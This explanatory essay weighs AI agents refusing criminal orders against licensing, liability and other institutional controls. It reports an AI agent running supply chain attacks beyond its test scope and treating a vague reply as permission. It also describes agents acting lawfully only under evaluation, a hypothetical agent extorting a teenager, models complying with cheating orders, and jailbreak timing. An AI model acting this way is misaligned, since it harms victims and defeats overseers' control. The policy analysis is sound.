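# Institutional alternatives to agent-level refusal for preventing AI-enabled crime

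## What is the dispute between refusal by the agent and control by institutions?

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that takes actions on a computer, such as browsing the web, writing and running software, sending messages and moving money. People commit many crimes by these means, so an agent that does whatever its user asks can commit them too. Researchers in law and computer science disagree about how to prevent this. Some want developers to build agents that refuse illegal orders. Others want agents to serve their users faithfully and would leave crime prevention to governments, companies and courts, as societies already do with cars and bank accounts.

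### Agents, principals and intent alignment

Much of the vocabulary comes from the law of agency, which deals with one party (the agent) acting for another (the principal). An AI agent's principal is usually the user, the person or organisation that gives it tasks. The developer trains the underlying model and the deployer makes it available to others, though one company often does both.

Definitions of an agent vary. In *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 *Fordham Law Review* article, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues defined it as a system that can do anything a person can do at a computer, and do it as well as a human expert. They had in mind the agents that companies hoped to build. They accepted that a statute would need a looser definition, since an agent with most of those abilities would raise most of the same problems.

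An AI system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its principal wants. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) call intent alignment an unsolved technical problem. Solving it would not by itself prevent crime, because a principal may want something illegal, and an intent-aligned agent working for a fraudster would help with the fraud.

Agent-level refusal means that an AI agent declines to carry out an illegal order, or to use illegal means to carry out a lawful one. The second kind of refusal covers crimes that nobody ordered. For example, a manager may tell an agent to win more customers, and the agent may find that lying to them works best.

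### The proposal for law-following AI

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law should place duties directly on AI agents, and should require developers and others responsible for agents to design them to obey a broad set of laws even when their principals order otherwise. They call such agents law-following AIs and model them on human employees. The law of agency obliges employees to follow only lawful instructions, and employees who commit crimes on a boss's orders are personally liable. The threat of prison that helps deter employees doesn't apply to an AI agent, because no court can imprison it.

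Without that check, they argue, a loyal agent would be an "AI henchman" that obeys the law only to keep its principal out of trouble, much as a drug courier keeps to the speed limit, and breaks it whenever the gain outweighs the risk. They borrow from legal philosophy the contrast between Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who cares only about what the courts will do to him, and H.L.A. Hart's account of people who accept a legal rule as a guide to their conduct. A henchman would also have some advantages over a human accomplice. It has no reason to testify against its principal in return for a lighter sentence, and it can hide a crime even from the principal, who can then truthfully deny knowing about it.

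One of their illustrations is set in 2028. A criminal group has placed an agent in an online chat server for cryptocurrency enthusiasts, under the name Zeke Milan, to find and extort members who have just made a lot of money. Kendall, who is 16, posts a screenshot showing that his $1,000 stake in a coin is now worth more than $100,000. The agent uses records bought from data brokers to match an email address he once posted to his real name. It compiles contact details for hundreds of his relatives, classmates and other acquaintances, and fabricates compromising images of him. It then emails him, threatening to send the images to everyone on the list unless he hands over 90 per cent of the coins within twenty-four hours. Kendall sends $90,000. The agent passes the money through a mixer, a service that obscures where cryptocurrency came from, and delivers it to the group.

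A human who did this would be committing extortion, money laundering, and other federal crimes. The agent was intent-aligned and did not malfunction. Each step served what its principals wanted. A law-following agent would have refused the original instruction before looking up anyone's name.

O'Keefe and colleagues do not ask agents to obey every law. They care most about the core of criminal and constitutional law, along with basic tort law, and would let an agent run some legal risk. They are most confident about applying the requirement to agents that exercise government power, where immunity rules weaken lawsuits, and are unsure when to impose it elsewhere. Kendall's extortion case best illustrates the danger of an obedient agent, but the extortionists are private criminals, so the case falls where O'Keefe and colleagues are least certain.

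Earlier schemes of this sort relied on programmers to translate particular statutes into code. O'Keefe and colleagues rely instead on language models' ability to read statutes and case law directly. That ability does not ensure that an agent will obey the law, but it has improved quickly. In the workshop proceedings, O'Keefe and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while the company's later o3 model earned several A+ grades.

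### The case for relying on enforcement

Sceptics accept that people will ask agents to commit crimes, but doubt that building agents to refuse is worth the effort. Their argument assumes that developers have already solved alignment, so that an agent reliably does what its principal wants and the principal can fairly be held responsible for the result.

Sceptics of agent-level refusal argue first that it is difficult to build. No programmer has a definition of lawbreaking precise enough to write into software as a rule the agent cannot break. A developer who could train an agent to recognise illegal acts could also train it to do what people want, which would make a more useful product. Sceptics compare the task to raising a law-abiding teenager. Parents explain the rules and set consequences for breaking them, but they don't try to rewire the teenager's neurons to make forbidden acts impossible,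 and wouldn't know how.

On this view, existing law enforcement already supplies most of the benefit of refusal by agents. A person with no moral objection to murder will still usually refrain for fear of prison. If courts hold principals responsible for what their agents do, principals have a similar reason to stop their agents from breaking the law, and a loyal agent has a reason to keep its principal out of court. Criminals would have better tools, but the police would have AI too, and could use it to investigate suspicious activity and infer the motive behind it. The law could also give AI systems fewer rights than people have, which would make investigations easier.

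The sceptics' last argument is that a principal whose agent refuses an order can switch to another agent, perhaps one built on an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. Refusal then stops a determined offender only if every agent the offender can get refuses.

O'Keefe and colleagues report that some of the legal scholars at the Cambridge workshop also trusted enforcement, and thought existing liability rules, suitably adapted, could give private companies adequate incentives. One such rule was respondeat superior, which makes an employer liable for wrongs an employee commits on the job. Others doubted that liability would provide those incentives, because AI companies buy insurance against such claims. Liability then changes a company's behaviour only if the insurer prices the risk accurately or actively helps to reduce it, and insurers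 seem to have done little to improve security practices in the comparable field of cybersecurity. This is a serious doubt about companies with assets and a registered address, but the insurance market is irrelevant to Kendall's extortionists, who intend to stay hidden.

Control by institutions depends on the assumption about alignment. If agents are not aligned, the police cannot trust the ones they are supposed to rely on, and a principal may be punished for an act that he neither ordered nor foresaw. But the same assumption greatly weakens the complaint about difficulty, because a developer who can make an agent reliably do as it is told can presumably tell it to stay within the criminal law. The developer must still make the agent follow that instruction against the wishes of the user it serves. That problem is narrower than writing the law into software, but it is not trivial. O'Keefe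 and colleagues themselves observed in 2025 that alignment techniques frequently failed in the leading models of the time.

They also think that law is a better training target than morality, because statutes and judgments are written down and courts settle disputes about what they mean. This is true, but the sceptics want to train agents on what the principal wants, not on morality, and an agent that is unsure what the principal wants can often just ask.

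### Do the replies to the sceptics succeed?

Defenders of refusal answer that punishment depends on catching someone, and that capable agents may be very hard to catch. O'Keefe and colleagues expect AI henchmen to operate across borders and behind layers of software that hide their identity, and say that proving causation may also be difficult. A principal who knows this has a strong incentive to supervise loosely and ask no questions. Unlike a human employee, an agent left unsupervised would not fear being punished itself.

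This is a persuasive objection to punishment after the fact, and the extortion story supports it. Kendall knows only a pseudonym, an anonymous email address and the wallet to which he sent the money, so even a very generous liability rule would leave him with nobody to sue. The sceptics can respond that police agents will improve alongside criminal ones. Perhaps they will, but neither side has shown whether police or criminals will gain more. The objection is much weaker against controls that operate before the crime. A company that checks its customers' identities before giving them access to a capable agent can make extortion harder without detecting it. Evasion also does not answer the chauffeur argument against refusal, because extortionists who can hide from the police can also pick an agent that does not refuse.

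Another reply to the sceptics applies even if their mechanism works and courts do hold principals liable. A loyal agent that takes this liability into account must estimate whether an act would break the law, and then how likely anyone is to detect the act and trace it to the principal. Society seems to have little reason to want the agent to make the second estimate. An agent that made only the first, and declined whatever was too likely to be illegal, would have a simpler job and would gain nothing by hiding what it did.

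The difference is easy to see in symbols. Let *q* be the probability that an act is illegal, *d* the probability that someone detects an illegal act and pins it on the principal, *L* the penalty that follows, and *B* the benefit to the principal. An agent that cares only about its principal's liability goes ahead when

*B* > *q* × *d* × *L*.

A law-following agent goes ahead only when *q* is below a fixed limit, whatever the other values are. Take Kendall's $90,000 as *B*, and suppose for illustration that the act is certainly illegal and that the extortionists would pay $1 million to avoid the penalty. If the chance of detection, *d*, is 20 per cent, the expected penalty is $200,000 and the liability-minded agent holds back. If a false name and a mixer cut that chance to 5 per cent, the expected penalty falls to $50,000 and the agent proceeds. Concealment cannot change the law-following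 agent's decision in this way, because that agent's rule does not include *d*.

O'Keefe and colleagues describe a way to estimate *q* that keeps the two separate. The agent could predict how a court would rule, but its designers would forbid it to base that prediction on bribing a judge or hiding evidence.

An agent able to make liability work as a deterrent already has most of the legal knowledge that refusal requires, so the sceptics cannot easily dismiss refusal as a demand for a new ability. This reasoning is sound, but it gives nobody a motive to build the better agent. A rule without *d* is good for Kendall and bad for the extortionists, and the extortionists choose the agent. O'Keefe and colleagues describe every such constraint as a "tax on the principal's goals" and expect a market for henchmen if the law does nothing to prevent one.

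A law-following agent does not predict liability, but such a prediction is useful because it reflects how police and courts actually behave, including which rules they have quietly stopped enforcing. An agent that ignores this may apply the law more strictly than anyone wanted. Participants in Cambridge worried about this. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, people often resent perfect enforcement even of traffic laws they approve of, and automated compliance could give rarely enforced rules a force that legislators never intended. The chauffeur's employer can therefore object that his country does not really enforce the limit he wants to break, but an extortionist has no such excuse. This suggests confining refusal to serious crimes, where strictness places little burden on honest users.

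Neither reply stops the employer from hiring another driver. The only real answer is to make other drivers hard to find, and for this O'Keefe and colleagues turn to institutions. For high-stakes settings, especially in government, they suggest testing agents before deployment and permitting only those that pass. They also raise the possibility of credentials that would let one agent confirm that another is law-following before dealing with it, and of computer chips that would run only certified agents. They are more cautious about approval rules for private developers, which could hold back innovation and intrude on personal liberty. Still, it is hard to see how refusal could constrain a determined criminal without a licensing authority or something like one.

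### The institutional remedies

An institutional control is a check on AI-enabled crime that a government, company or other body applies, regardless of the agent's disposition. Liability is the most familiar example. Several other controls would apply at different points in Kendall's story.

Under licensing, a company would need official permission to deploy capable agents, so the extortionists' supplier would have had to satisfy a regulator before taking on customers. Know-your-customer checks would require that supplier to verify who its customers are, and perhaps to ask what they want the agent for. Agent identifiers would link "Zeke Milan" to a responsible person or organisation, and audit logs would preserve the agent's instructions and actions for investigators. Under platform enforcement, the company that serves the model would watch for misuse and ban the account. Gatekeepers, third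 parties such as banks and web hosts, would withhold the services the extortionists need to operate and get paid.

Licensing and identity checks work before the harmful act, while logs are mostly useful afterward, when someone has to reconstruct what happened. The main attraction of these remedies is that none requires the agent to respect the law. But each needs an organization willing to run it and an offender who can't avoid it, and a group that runs a copy of a model on its own machines may never be subject to the supplier's checks.

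### What each side concedes

Each side wants to keep the other's safeguard. O'Keefe and colleagues call refusal a "useful complement" to holding principals liable, and would keep damages and fines in place. In the workshop proceedings, they repeat that law-following AI is not meant to replace lawsuits against principals. They want refusal for cases that lawsuits handle badly, such as those involving government. Lawsuits also work badly when an agent uses criminal means to satisfy an innocent request, because it would be unjust to hold the principal fully responsible.

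The sceptics grant that guaranteed compliance with the law would probably be better than enforcement, all else being equal. They do not object to penalties aimed directly at AI systems, though they think these would be unnecessary once alignment is solved. They would prefer to stop crime at the agent level if developers could do so for every agent. But they doubt that anyone can guarantee compliance at a reasonable cost, or extend that guarantee to the agent a criminal turns to after the first one refuses.

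## What does an agent's refusal stop, and what does it miss?

Whether refusal is worth building depends partly on how often agents turn down criminal work. Researchers usually measure this by giving a model a dishonest or illegal instruction and recording whether it complies. In 2024 Andriushchenko and colleagues released AgentHarm, a set of 110 openly malicious tasks for agents in areas such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment. They found that leading models carried out many of the tasks even when nobody tried to trick them. Those models are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

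### How often do models refuse?

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and language models respond to orders to cheat. In one task, a participant sees a die roll in private and earns one US cent for each point reported, so reporting a six every time earns the most. The researchers asked 390 people to write instructions for an agent to report for them. They gave these instructions to GPT-4 and to 975 other people, who earned more if they followed them. They later repeated the test with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. A second task imitated tax evasion. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, knowing that a 35 per cent tax on it would go to the Red Cross.

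When told to cheat as much as possible, human agents complied roughly 25 to 40 per cent of the time, even though refusing cost them money. The models complied about 60 per cent of the time in the tax task and 95 per cent in the die-roll task. Llama 3.3, the only open-weight model of the four, complied least in the die-roll task, at 79 per cent, compared with 98 per cent for the others.

Köbis and colleagues then tried adding warnings, which ranged from a reminder that dishonesty violates principles of fairness to a strict prohibition on misreporting a die roll under any circumstances. They placed each warning either in the system's background instructions or at the end of the user's message. The strict prohibition in the user's message worked best, but it is also the least practical safeguard, because somebody would have to write a separate prohibition for each kind of wrongdoing and insert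 it into messages from the people who want the wrongdoing.

These experiments don't show how a current agent would respond to an order to extort a teenager. The stakes were a few cents, lying about a die roll in an experiment is not a crime, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. The models also complied less often in the tax task, which Köbis and colleagues suggest may be because tax evasion is a familiar wrong. Graver crimes may therefore draw more refusals. The comparison with people is harder to dismiss, because O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to resemble human employees. Many of the people in these experiments refused a dishonest order at their own expense, and the models refused much less often.

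Tests of more serious crimes had less alarming results, though refusal may not be the whole reason. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, involving romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. The researchers asked for criminal help over several successive prompts to imitate how offenders work, which most single-prompt tests do not do. According to MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026), the institute tested 14 models and found little practical help for fraud. It also found that "uncensored" open-weight models posed more risk than closed models with guardrails.

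A model can be unhelpful to a fraudster because it refuses or because its advice is poor, so the overall result is weak evidence about refusal. The gap between guarded and uncensored models is better evidence that safeguards have some effect, although the models may differ in other ways. The test covered only models that produce text, and an agent that can send the messages and move the money might be far more useful to a fraudster.

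Developers publish their own results in system cards, the documents that accompany a model's release. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is less likely overall than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company added a caution that a lack of observed failures did not prove the model reliable in every setting. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) supports that caution by warning of "performative compliance", in which an agent learns to behave lawfully under evaluation but behaves differently once oversight weakens. Refusal rates from tests would then overstate how often the agent refuses in actual use.

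Even an accurate refusal rate can overstate protection against a persistent user. Suppose an agent refuses 95 per cent of requests for help with a certain fraud, and each new wording has an independent 5 per cent chance of success. The probability that the agent refuses 20 attempts in a row is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, so the fraudster has about a 64 per cent chance of getting help at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since an agent that refuses one request tends to refuse close variants. But unless somebody closes the account, the fraudster can keep trying with little effort or expense.

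### Facts the agent cannot check

The legality of some acts depends on facts the agent can't see. A penetration test, in which a security specialist breaks into a network to find its weaknesses, is lawful only if the network's owner consents. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a case with consent, in which AISI disabled the safeguards on several OpenAI models and had them try to gain administrative control of part of Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. Similar work against a real company without its consent would be a serious crime, but the agent might see much the same thing in both cases. A user's claim to own the network doesn't settle the matter, because a criminal could make the same claim.

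Models nevertheless seem to give such assurances considerable weight. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) includes an example in which three leading models refused one request but complied with another that differed only in its introductory text. The framework's designers would instead weigh how much a request contributes to an attack, and how risky that is, against its value to defenders and how often legitimate users need it. *Same Request, Different Outcome*, an account of the work by the AI security company Irregular, explains that experts labelled the sample requests by technical content and deliberately ignored what the user claimed to intend.

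This would make refusals more consistent and make it harder to talk the agent out of them. But the agent would no longer judge whether a particular act is legal, so a consultant with a signed contract and a thief without one would get the same answer. The developer must still choose between turning away some honest specialists and helping some criminals.

An agent that lacks the relevant facts may also guess about the user. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a law-following agent that learns in training that men commit more violent crime than women, and then refuses to do something for a man that it would do for a woman. That could breach discrimination law. An outside body that checked the consultant's contract could give the agent the missing fact, so it would not have to guess.

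### Divided tasks and aggregate harm

An offender can hide the purpose of a crime by splitting it into requests that people also make for innocent reasons. Kendall's extortionists could have asked one agent who owned an email address, another for a list of someone's relatives and classmates, and a third how to receive cryptocurrency. Within one conversation, an agent can take earlier requests into account. If the group spreads its requests over several accounts or companies, each agent receives only a fragment, and only someone who can compare sessions can see the pattern.

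However, a group that splits up a crime still needs somebody to plan it, hand out the pieces and assemble the results, which is much of the work it wanted the agent to do. Some pieces are also plainly criminal on their own, such as a request for compromising images of a 16-year-old or for a message threatening to send them to his classmates. A skilled offender can get useful help this way from agents that refuse criminal orders, but an unskilled one cannot hand over the whole crime.

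In other cases nobody hides anything, and the harm arises only when many people use agents in the same way. Köbis and colleagues give the example of a rental pricing algorithm that led to price-fixing when landlords delegated decisions to it. The US Justice Department sued the company behind it, RealPage, in 2024. A landlord can legally ask an agent what rent to charge, but if competing landlords all rely on the same system, their rents may rise together as though they had secretly agreed. An agent that works for one landlord may have no information about the others, whereas a competition authority can examine the whole market. The agent's refusal would also achieve little if the other landlords' agents kept advising them.

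### Is safety a property of the model?

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor generalise from such cases in their 2024 essay *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*. They argue that whether a model's output is harmful usually depends on the context in which it is used, and that the model often lacks this context. One of their examples is a phishing email, which a fraudster sends to trick someone into giving up passwords or money. Its text may look just like an ordinary business message, and the danger may lie in a link that the sender adds afterwards. A developer could reliably stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in the filters that email services already run.

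This argument is convincing for a model that writes one email, but less so for an agent that conducts a whole fraud. That agent must choose the victims, send the messages and collect the money, so it has much of the context that the email-writing model lacks. The agent that extorted Kendall, for example, had enough context to identify the purpose of the threat. The penetration test remains hard to judge even for an agent with wide access, because it may have no way to confirm that a contract is genuine.

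Some evidence supports the sceptics' objection that an offender can switch agents. In a supplementary experiment, Köbis and colleagues let people choose an agent after seeing its past die-roll reports. People preferred dishonest agents, and were more willing to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. AISI also found in 2026 that two recent open-weight models had cyber skills similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A group that switched to an open model, perhaps a copy with its refusals already removed, would therefore give up only a few months of progress.

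Defenders of refusal reply that delay and inconvenience are worth having, because many would-be offenders lack the skill or patience to overcome them. There is some evidence that the inconvenience has grown. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 press release from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, reports that the institute's testers found some way around every system they examined. But the time they needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting past a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase.

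Those testers are experts, and an ordinary fraudster might need much longer or never succeed. But one person who finds a universal jailbreak can sell or publish it, and in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique for generating such jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A few hours' work would hardly discourage a group that expects $90,000 from a single victim. Refusal is probably most effective against opportunists and against crimes that bring in little money.

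### Illegal means that nobody ordered

When an agent is given a lawful task but plans to do it by illegal means, it has no illegal order to refuse. It must recognise that its own plan is illegal and find a lawful one.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes a security test that AISI reported on 28 September 2026. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra and two earlier models in a simulation. In 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra completed a supply chain attack against targets outside the scope of the test. Such an attack reaches its victims through software they rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 per cent of runs, and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra still did this occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. It often asked for permission first, received an automated reply telling it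 to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated the reply as approval.

AISI ran the test without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are supposed to block such activity, so the results show the agent's own conduct and not what an ordinary customer would encounter. Astra may also have recognised the simulation and acted differently because of it. AISI nevertheless thinks it possible that the model would attempt the same thing elsewhere. In an earlier AISI test with live internet access, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. OpenAI says that two of the 19 events involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the others involved another company's models.

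Astra's results seem to contradict OpenAI's claim that it violates restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both could be correct, because a model's average conduct can improve while its conduct in one kind of situation gets worse. A good average in a system card is therefore weak reassurance about any particular crime. AISI says information from past incidents helped it assess the model, and that spotting failures with no precedent is still an open technical problem.

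An identity check would have made no difference in AISI's experiment, because the customer was a British government body with a lawful purpose and had told the agent where to stop. Other external controls might work better. AISI suggests monitoring and sandboxing (confining an agent to an isolated environment), but warns that both could become less reliable as models grow more capable.

Principals can also benefit from a crime without ordering it. In two other experiments, Köbis and colleagues varied how people delegated their die-roll reports to a machine. About 95 per cent of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. The share fell to about 75 per cent when they had to specify which number the machine should report for each roll, and to about 15 per cent when they could instead turn a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The last figure looks somewhat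 worse because the researchers counted any setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating, but the decline is very large.

The manager who asks only for more customers is in much the same position as the people with the dial. He never gives an illegal order, so an agent that refused only illegal orders would never refuse him.

### What refusal can do that institutions cannot

Refusal takes effect before the agent does anything, which becomes more valuable as agents get faster. In the Zero Energy exercise, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security. The simulated company had no security staff watching for intruders, so a real attack might take longer or fail. But a web host or police force trying to interrupt an attack of that length would have less than a day to notice it, understand it and act.

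An agent's refusal can also prevent a crime when no one knows who the offender is. The extortionists in Kendall's case remain anonymous whether or not their agent obeys them, but Kendall keeps his money if the agent refuses.

Refusal also works inside private systems, where outsiders see very little. Suppose a company runs an agent on its own servers, and an executive tells it to delete emails that a court has ordered the company to preserve. There is no payment for a bank to stop or website for a host to take down, and the company may have passed every identity check. O'Keefe and colleagues note that regulators may find it costly or even unfeasible to monitor compliance when AI systems are opaque and ubiquitous. But the agent has the instruction and perhaps the court order. If it refuses, the executive can ask an employee, who may object and may later testify. He can also delete the emails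 himself. Unless the agent's refusal leaves a record that somebody else can read, nobody will know that he asked it.

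## Would licensing deployers prevent crimes committed with agents?

A government could require a licence to run a capable agent, make logging a condition of the licence, and withdraw it from companies that keep no logs. The logs would record what an agent did, which might otherwise leave no record. Licensing is attractive because it applies to the company that supplies the agent, which usually has an address and a business to lose, even if the criminal who uses the agent has neither.

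### What a licence involves

A small company might rent a model from a large developer, connect it to email and payment services, and sell the result to other businesses as a sales agent. Under a licensing law, this company, the deployer, would have to apply to an authority before taking its first customer. *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023) proposes putting the burden of proof on the applicant, so deployment would be unlawful until the company had shown that its system was secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, appropriate and open to correction. The authority would study this evidence and might visit the company, much as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews clinical studies and sometimes inspects the manufacturer when it receives an application to sell a vaccine.

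The authority would then attach conditions. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, describes a framework from US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley under which licensed companies would have to manage risks, test models before deployment, report incidents and submit to audits. For agents that handle money and messages, an authority could set more specific conditions, such as requiring deployers to keep logs for two years, have a person approve large payments, answer complaints within a day and check customers' identities.

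Inspectors would later check whether the company was meeting these conditions. If it was not, the authority could order a correction, impose a fine, or suspend or revoke the licence. Deploying an agent without a licence would be an offence, which could be very useful to prosecutors. To convict the company that supplied Kendall's extortionists of being their accomplice, a prosecutor would usually have to prove that it knew what they were planning. To convict it of unlicensed deployment, the prosecutor would only have to prove that it supplied the agent and had no licence.

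Proposals differ on who should need a licence. Guha and colleagues report that Anderljung and colleagues (2023) suggested licences for developers who want to release very dangerous models widely. They also considered licensing development itself, because someone might steal a model before its release. *The AI Driver's Licence* instead proposes requiring users to hold a licence for any system that the European Union classes as high-risk. O'Keefe and colleagues observe that rules applied before harm occurs make more sense for developers than for civilian users, because developers are far fewer and can more easily bear the cost. Deployers fall between the two. They outnumber developers, but they decide what tools an agent gets and deal directly with its customers, so a licence aimed at preventing crime probably belongs with them.

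Other rules resemble licensing but let a company go ahead without official approval. Registration rules require a company to tell the government that it exists and what it is doing. Disclosure rules require it to publish information such as test results, and audit rules require it to let someone examine its systems or records. In practice these categories overlap. Guha and colleagues point out that American pesticide "registration" is really a licence, because officials weigh a pesticide's costs and benefits before they allow its use.

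### The case for permission in advance

The idea of licensing software in this way is older than today's AI agents. In 2017, Andrew Tutt's "An FDA for Algorithms" proposed an agency that could review and approve algorithms before companies put them on the market. Malgieri and Pasquale make the fullest case for licensing. They argue that companies treat small fines as a cost of doing business, that regulators have far fewer resources than the companies they supervise, and that lawsuits take years to establish a precedent. Licence fees could help pay for better regulators.

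They also argue that intervening late can cause harm. When Italy's data protection authority blocked the companion chatbot Replika and then ChatGPT in 2023, people who had come to depend on them were distressed. Approval in advance would spare regulators from choosing between leaving a harmful product available and banning one that people depend on, but only if the authority spotted the problem before approval. If it suspended the sales-agent company's licence a year later, every business that relied on the agent would lose it at once.

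Malgieri and Pasquale are mainly concerned with systems that discriminate, manipulate or make mistakes, but a criminal's agent may do none of these things to its user. The economics of liability provides a reason for licensing that applies more directly to crime.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argued that lawsuits work better than regulation when companies know more about their risks than regulators do. Lawsuits are also often cheaper to administer, because courts act only after harm occurs, whereas a regulator must supervise everyone. Regulation works better when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or when it would probably escape being sued. In both cases, the penalty a company expects from lawsuits is smaller than the harm it risks, so it takes too little care.

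Suppose the sales-agent company has $500,000 in assets, and each year there is a 2 per cent chance that somebody will use its agent for a fraud that costs the victims $5 million. Logs, payment limits and a complaints desk would cost $30,000 a year and reduce that chance to 0.5 per cent. These precautions are worth taking, because they reduce the expected loss by $75,000 a year. But a court cannot collect more than the company owns, so the precautions reduce its expected liability by only $7,500. If the victims have only an even chance of finding out who supplied the agent, that saving falls to $3,750, and a company that worried only about lawsuits would not spend the $30,000.

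A licence changes this calculation because an inspector can find that the logs are missing before any fraud happens, and the company could then lose its whole business. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that companies can seriously weaken penalties imposed after the harm by "judgment-proofing", which means keeping their assets out of a court's reach. A government could address this by requiring every deployer to carry insurance, but insurance would not help someone like Kendall, who cannot tell which company supplied the agent.

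Shavell's other two considerations count against licensing small deployers. The company knows its agent and its customers better than any official, and an authority would have to supervise many harmless businesses to find the careless ones. This suggests that licensing conditions should be few and easy to check. For example, an inspector does not need to understand how a company's model works to verify that the company keeps logs.

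### Entry barriers, vague standards and liberty

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson set out the main objections in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023). They expect an AI regulator to end up serving the companies it regulates. Established companies would help write the rules and benefit from those that raised their rivals' costs. They note that senators warmly received OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at a 2023 hearing where witnesses embraced several regulatory ideas. Altman proposed licensing at that hearing. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a generally pro-market think tank, argues similarly in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* that OpenAI and Anthropic could absorb the costs of approval much more easily than a start-up.

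This objection is a particular problem for a licence aimed at crime, because the companies least able to pay damages are also least able to pay for compliance. A $30,000 expense would be trivial for OpenAI, but it is 6 per cent of the sales-agent company's assets. Malgieri and Pasquale would ease the burden by starting with the largest companies, and suggest that some requirements might apply only to systems that affect more than a million people. That would protect small companies from excessive costs, but it would also exempt the deployers against which lawsuits are least effective. Requiring every deployer to meet a short list of inexpensive conditions seems a better compromise than imposing a demanding licence on a few.

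Deciding what an applicant must prove is also difficult. Car makers can run crash tests that imitate common accidents, but Guha and colleagues point out that nobody knows all the uses of a general-purpose model when its developer finishes training it. The authority must also decide which updates to a model require a new application. Thierer and Chilson say that some companies update AI systems weekly or even daily, so that many assessments would be obsolete before anyone completed them.

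The FDA had approved more than 500 medical devices that use AI by October 2022, and it has begun to let manufacturers obtain approval in advance for certain planned changes. But a medical device has a fairly definite purpose to test against, and nobody has an equally clear test of whether an agent will obey the law. AEI warns that a government certificate would give people a false sense of security. *Certified Safe* (2024) recommends that governments seriously consider approval rules for advanced models, but lists measures they should pursue before applying them.

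Thierer and Chilson attacked the comparison with medicines again in a 2026 sequel, *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*. The FDA first approved propranolol, a beta blocker, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. They cite estimates of thousands of deaths a year from this and similar delays. Officials become too cautious because they get blamed for a drug that harms people but not for one that arrives late. A drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, whereas an AI model may be out of date within 10 to 15 months.

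The harm caused by delay is a good reason to avoid lengthy reviews of every model. Drug approval is also a poor comparison for crime prevention because the FDA assesses whether a drug is safe and effective for the patients who take it, and clinical trials cannot reveal that a particular buyer wants to poison someone. Controls on pharmacies deal with that danger better. A pharmacy needs a licence, keeps records and follows rules about whom it may supply, but it does not have to reapply whenever a new drug comes out. A deployer's licence could work similarly. The authority would approve the company's procedures rather than certify the agent as safe, and the company could update its model without waiting for permission.

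Licensing may also threaten personal liberty. Thierer and Chilson argue that AI systems produce speech, so requiring approval for them resembles censorship before publication. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes more narrowly that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, the numerical values learned in training. A condition that limits how much money an agent can transfer seems easier to defend than a ban on publishing a model, because moving money is not ordinarily speech.

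O'Keefe and colleagues share the concern about liberty and remain undecided about approval rules for private companies. They add that strict limits on who may possess powerful agents could themselves be dangerous, and that nobody can sensibly settle the question without more specific proposals. In the meantime, they suggest considering lighter duties, such as requiring developers to disclose which laws they instruct their agents to follow and how reliably the agents do so, or to write down the precautions they intend to take.

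### Which current laws are licences?

In the United States, the states have acted first. California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Under the California law, companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check their claims (Singer, Bateman et al., *Trust but Verify*, 2026). Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028 (Tam, *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*). None of these laws amounts to licensing, because a developer may release a model without official approval.

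| Rule | Who must comply | Main requirement | Official permission first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Large developers | Publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents | No |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of the most powerful models | Safety frameworks and incident reports | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers of the most powerful models | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | No |
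| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers, with extra duties for the largest models | Documentation and, for the largest models, risk management | No |
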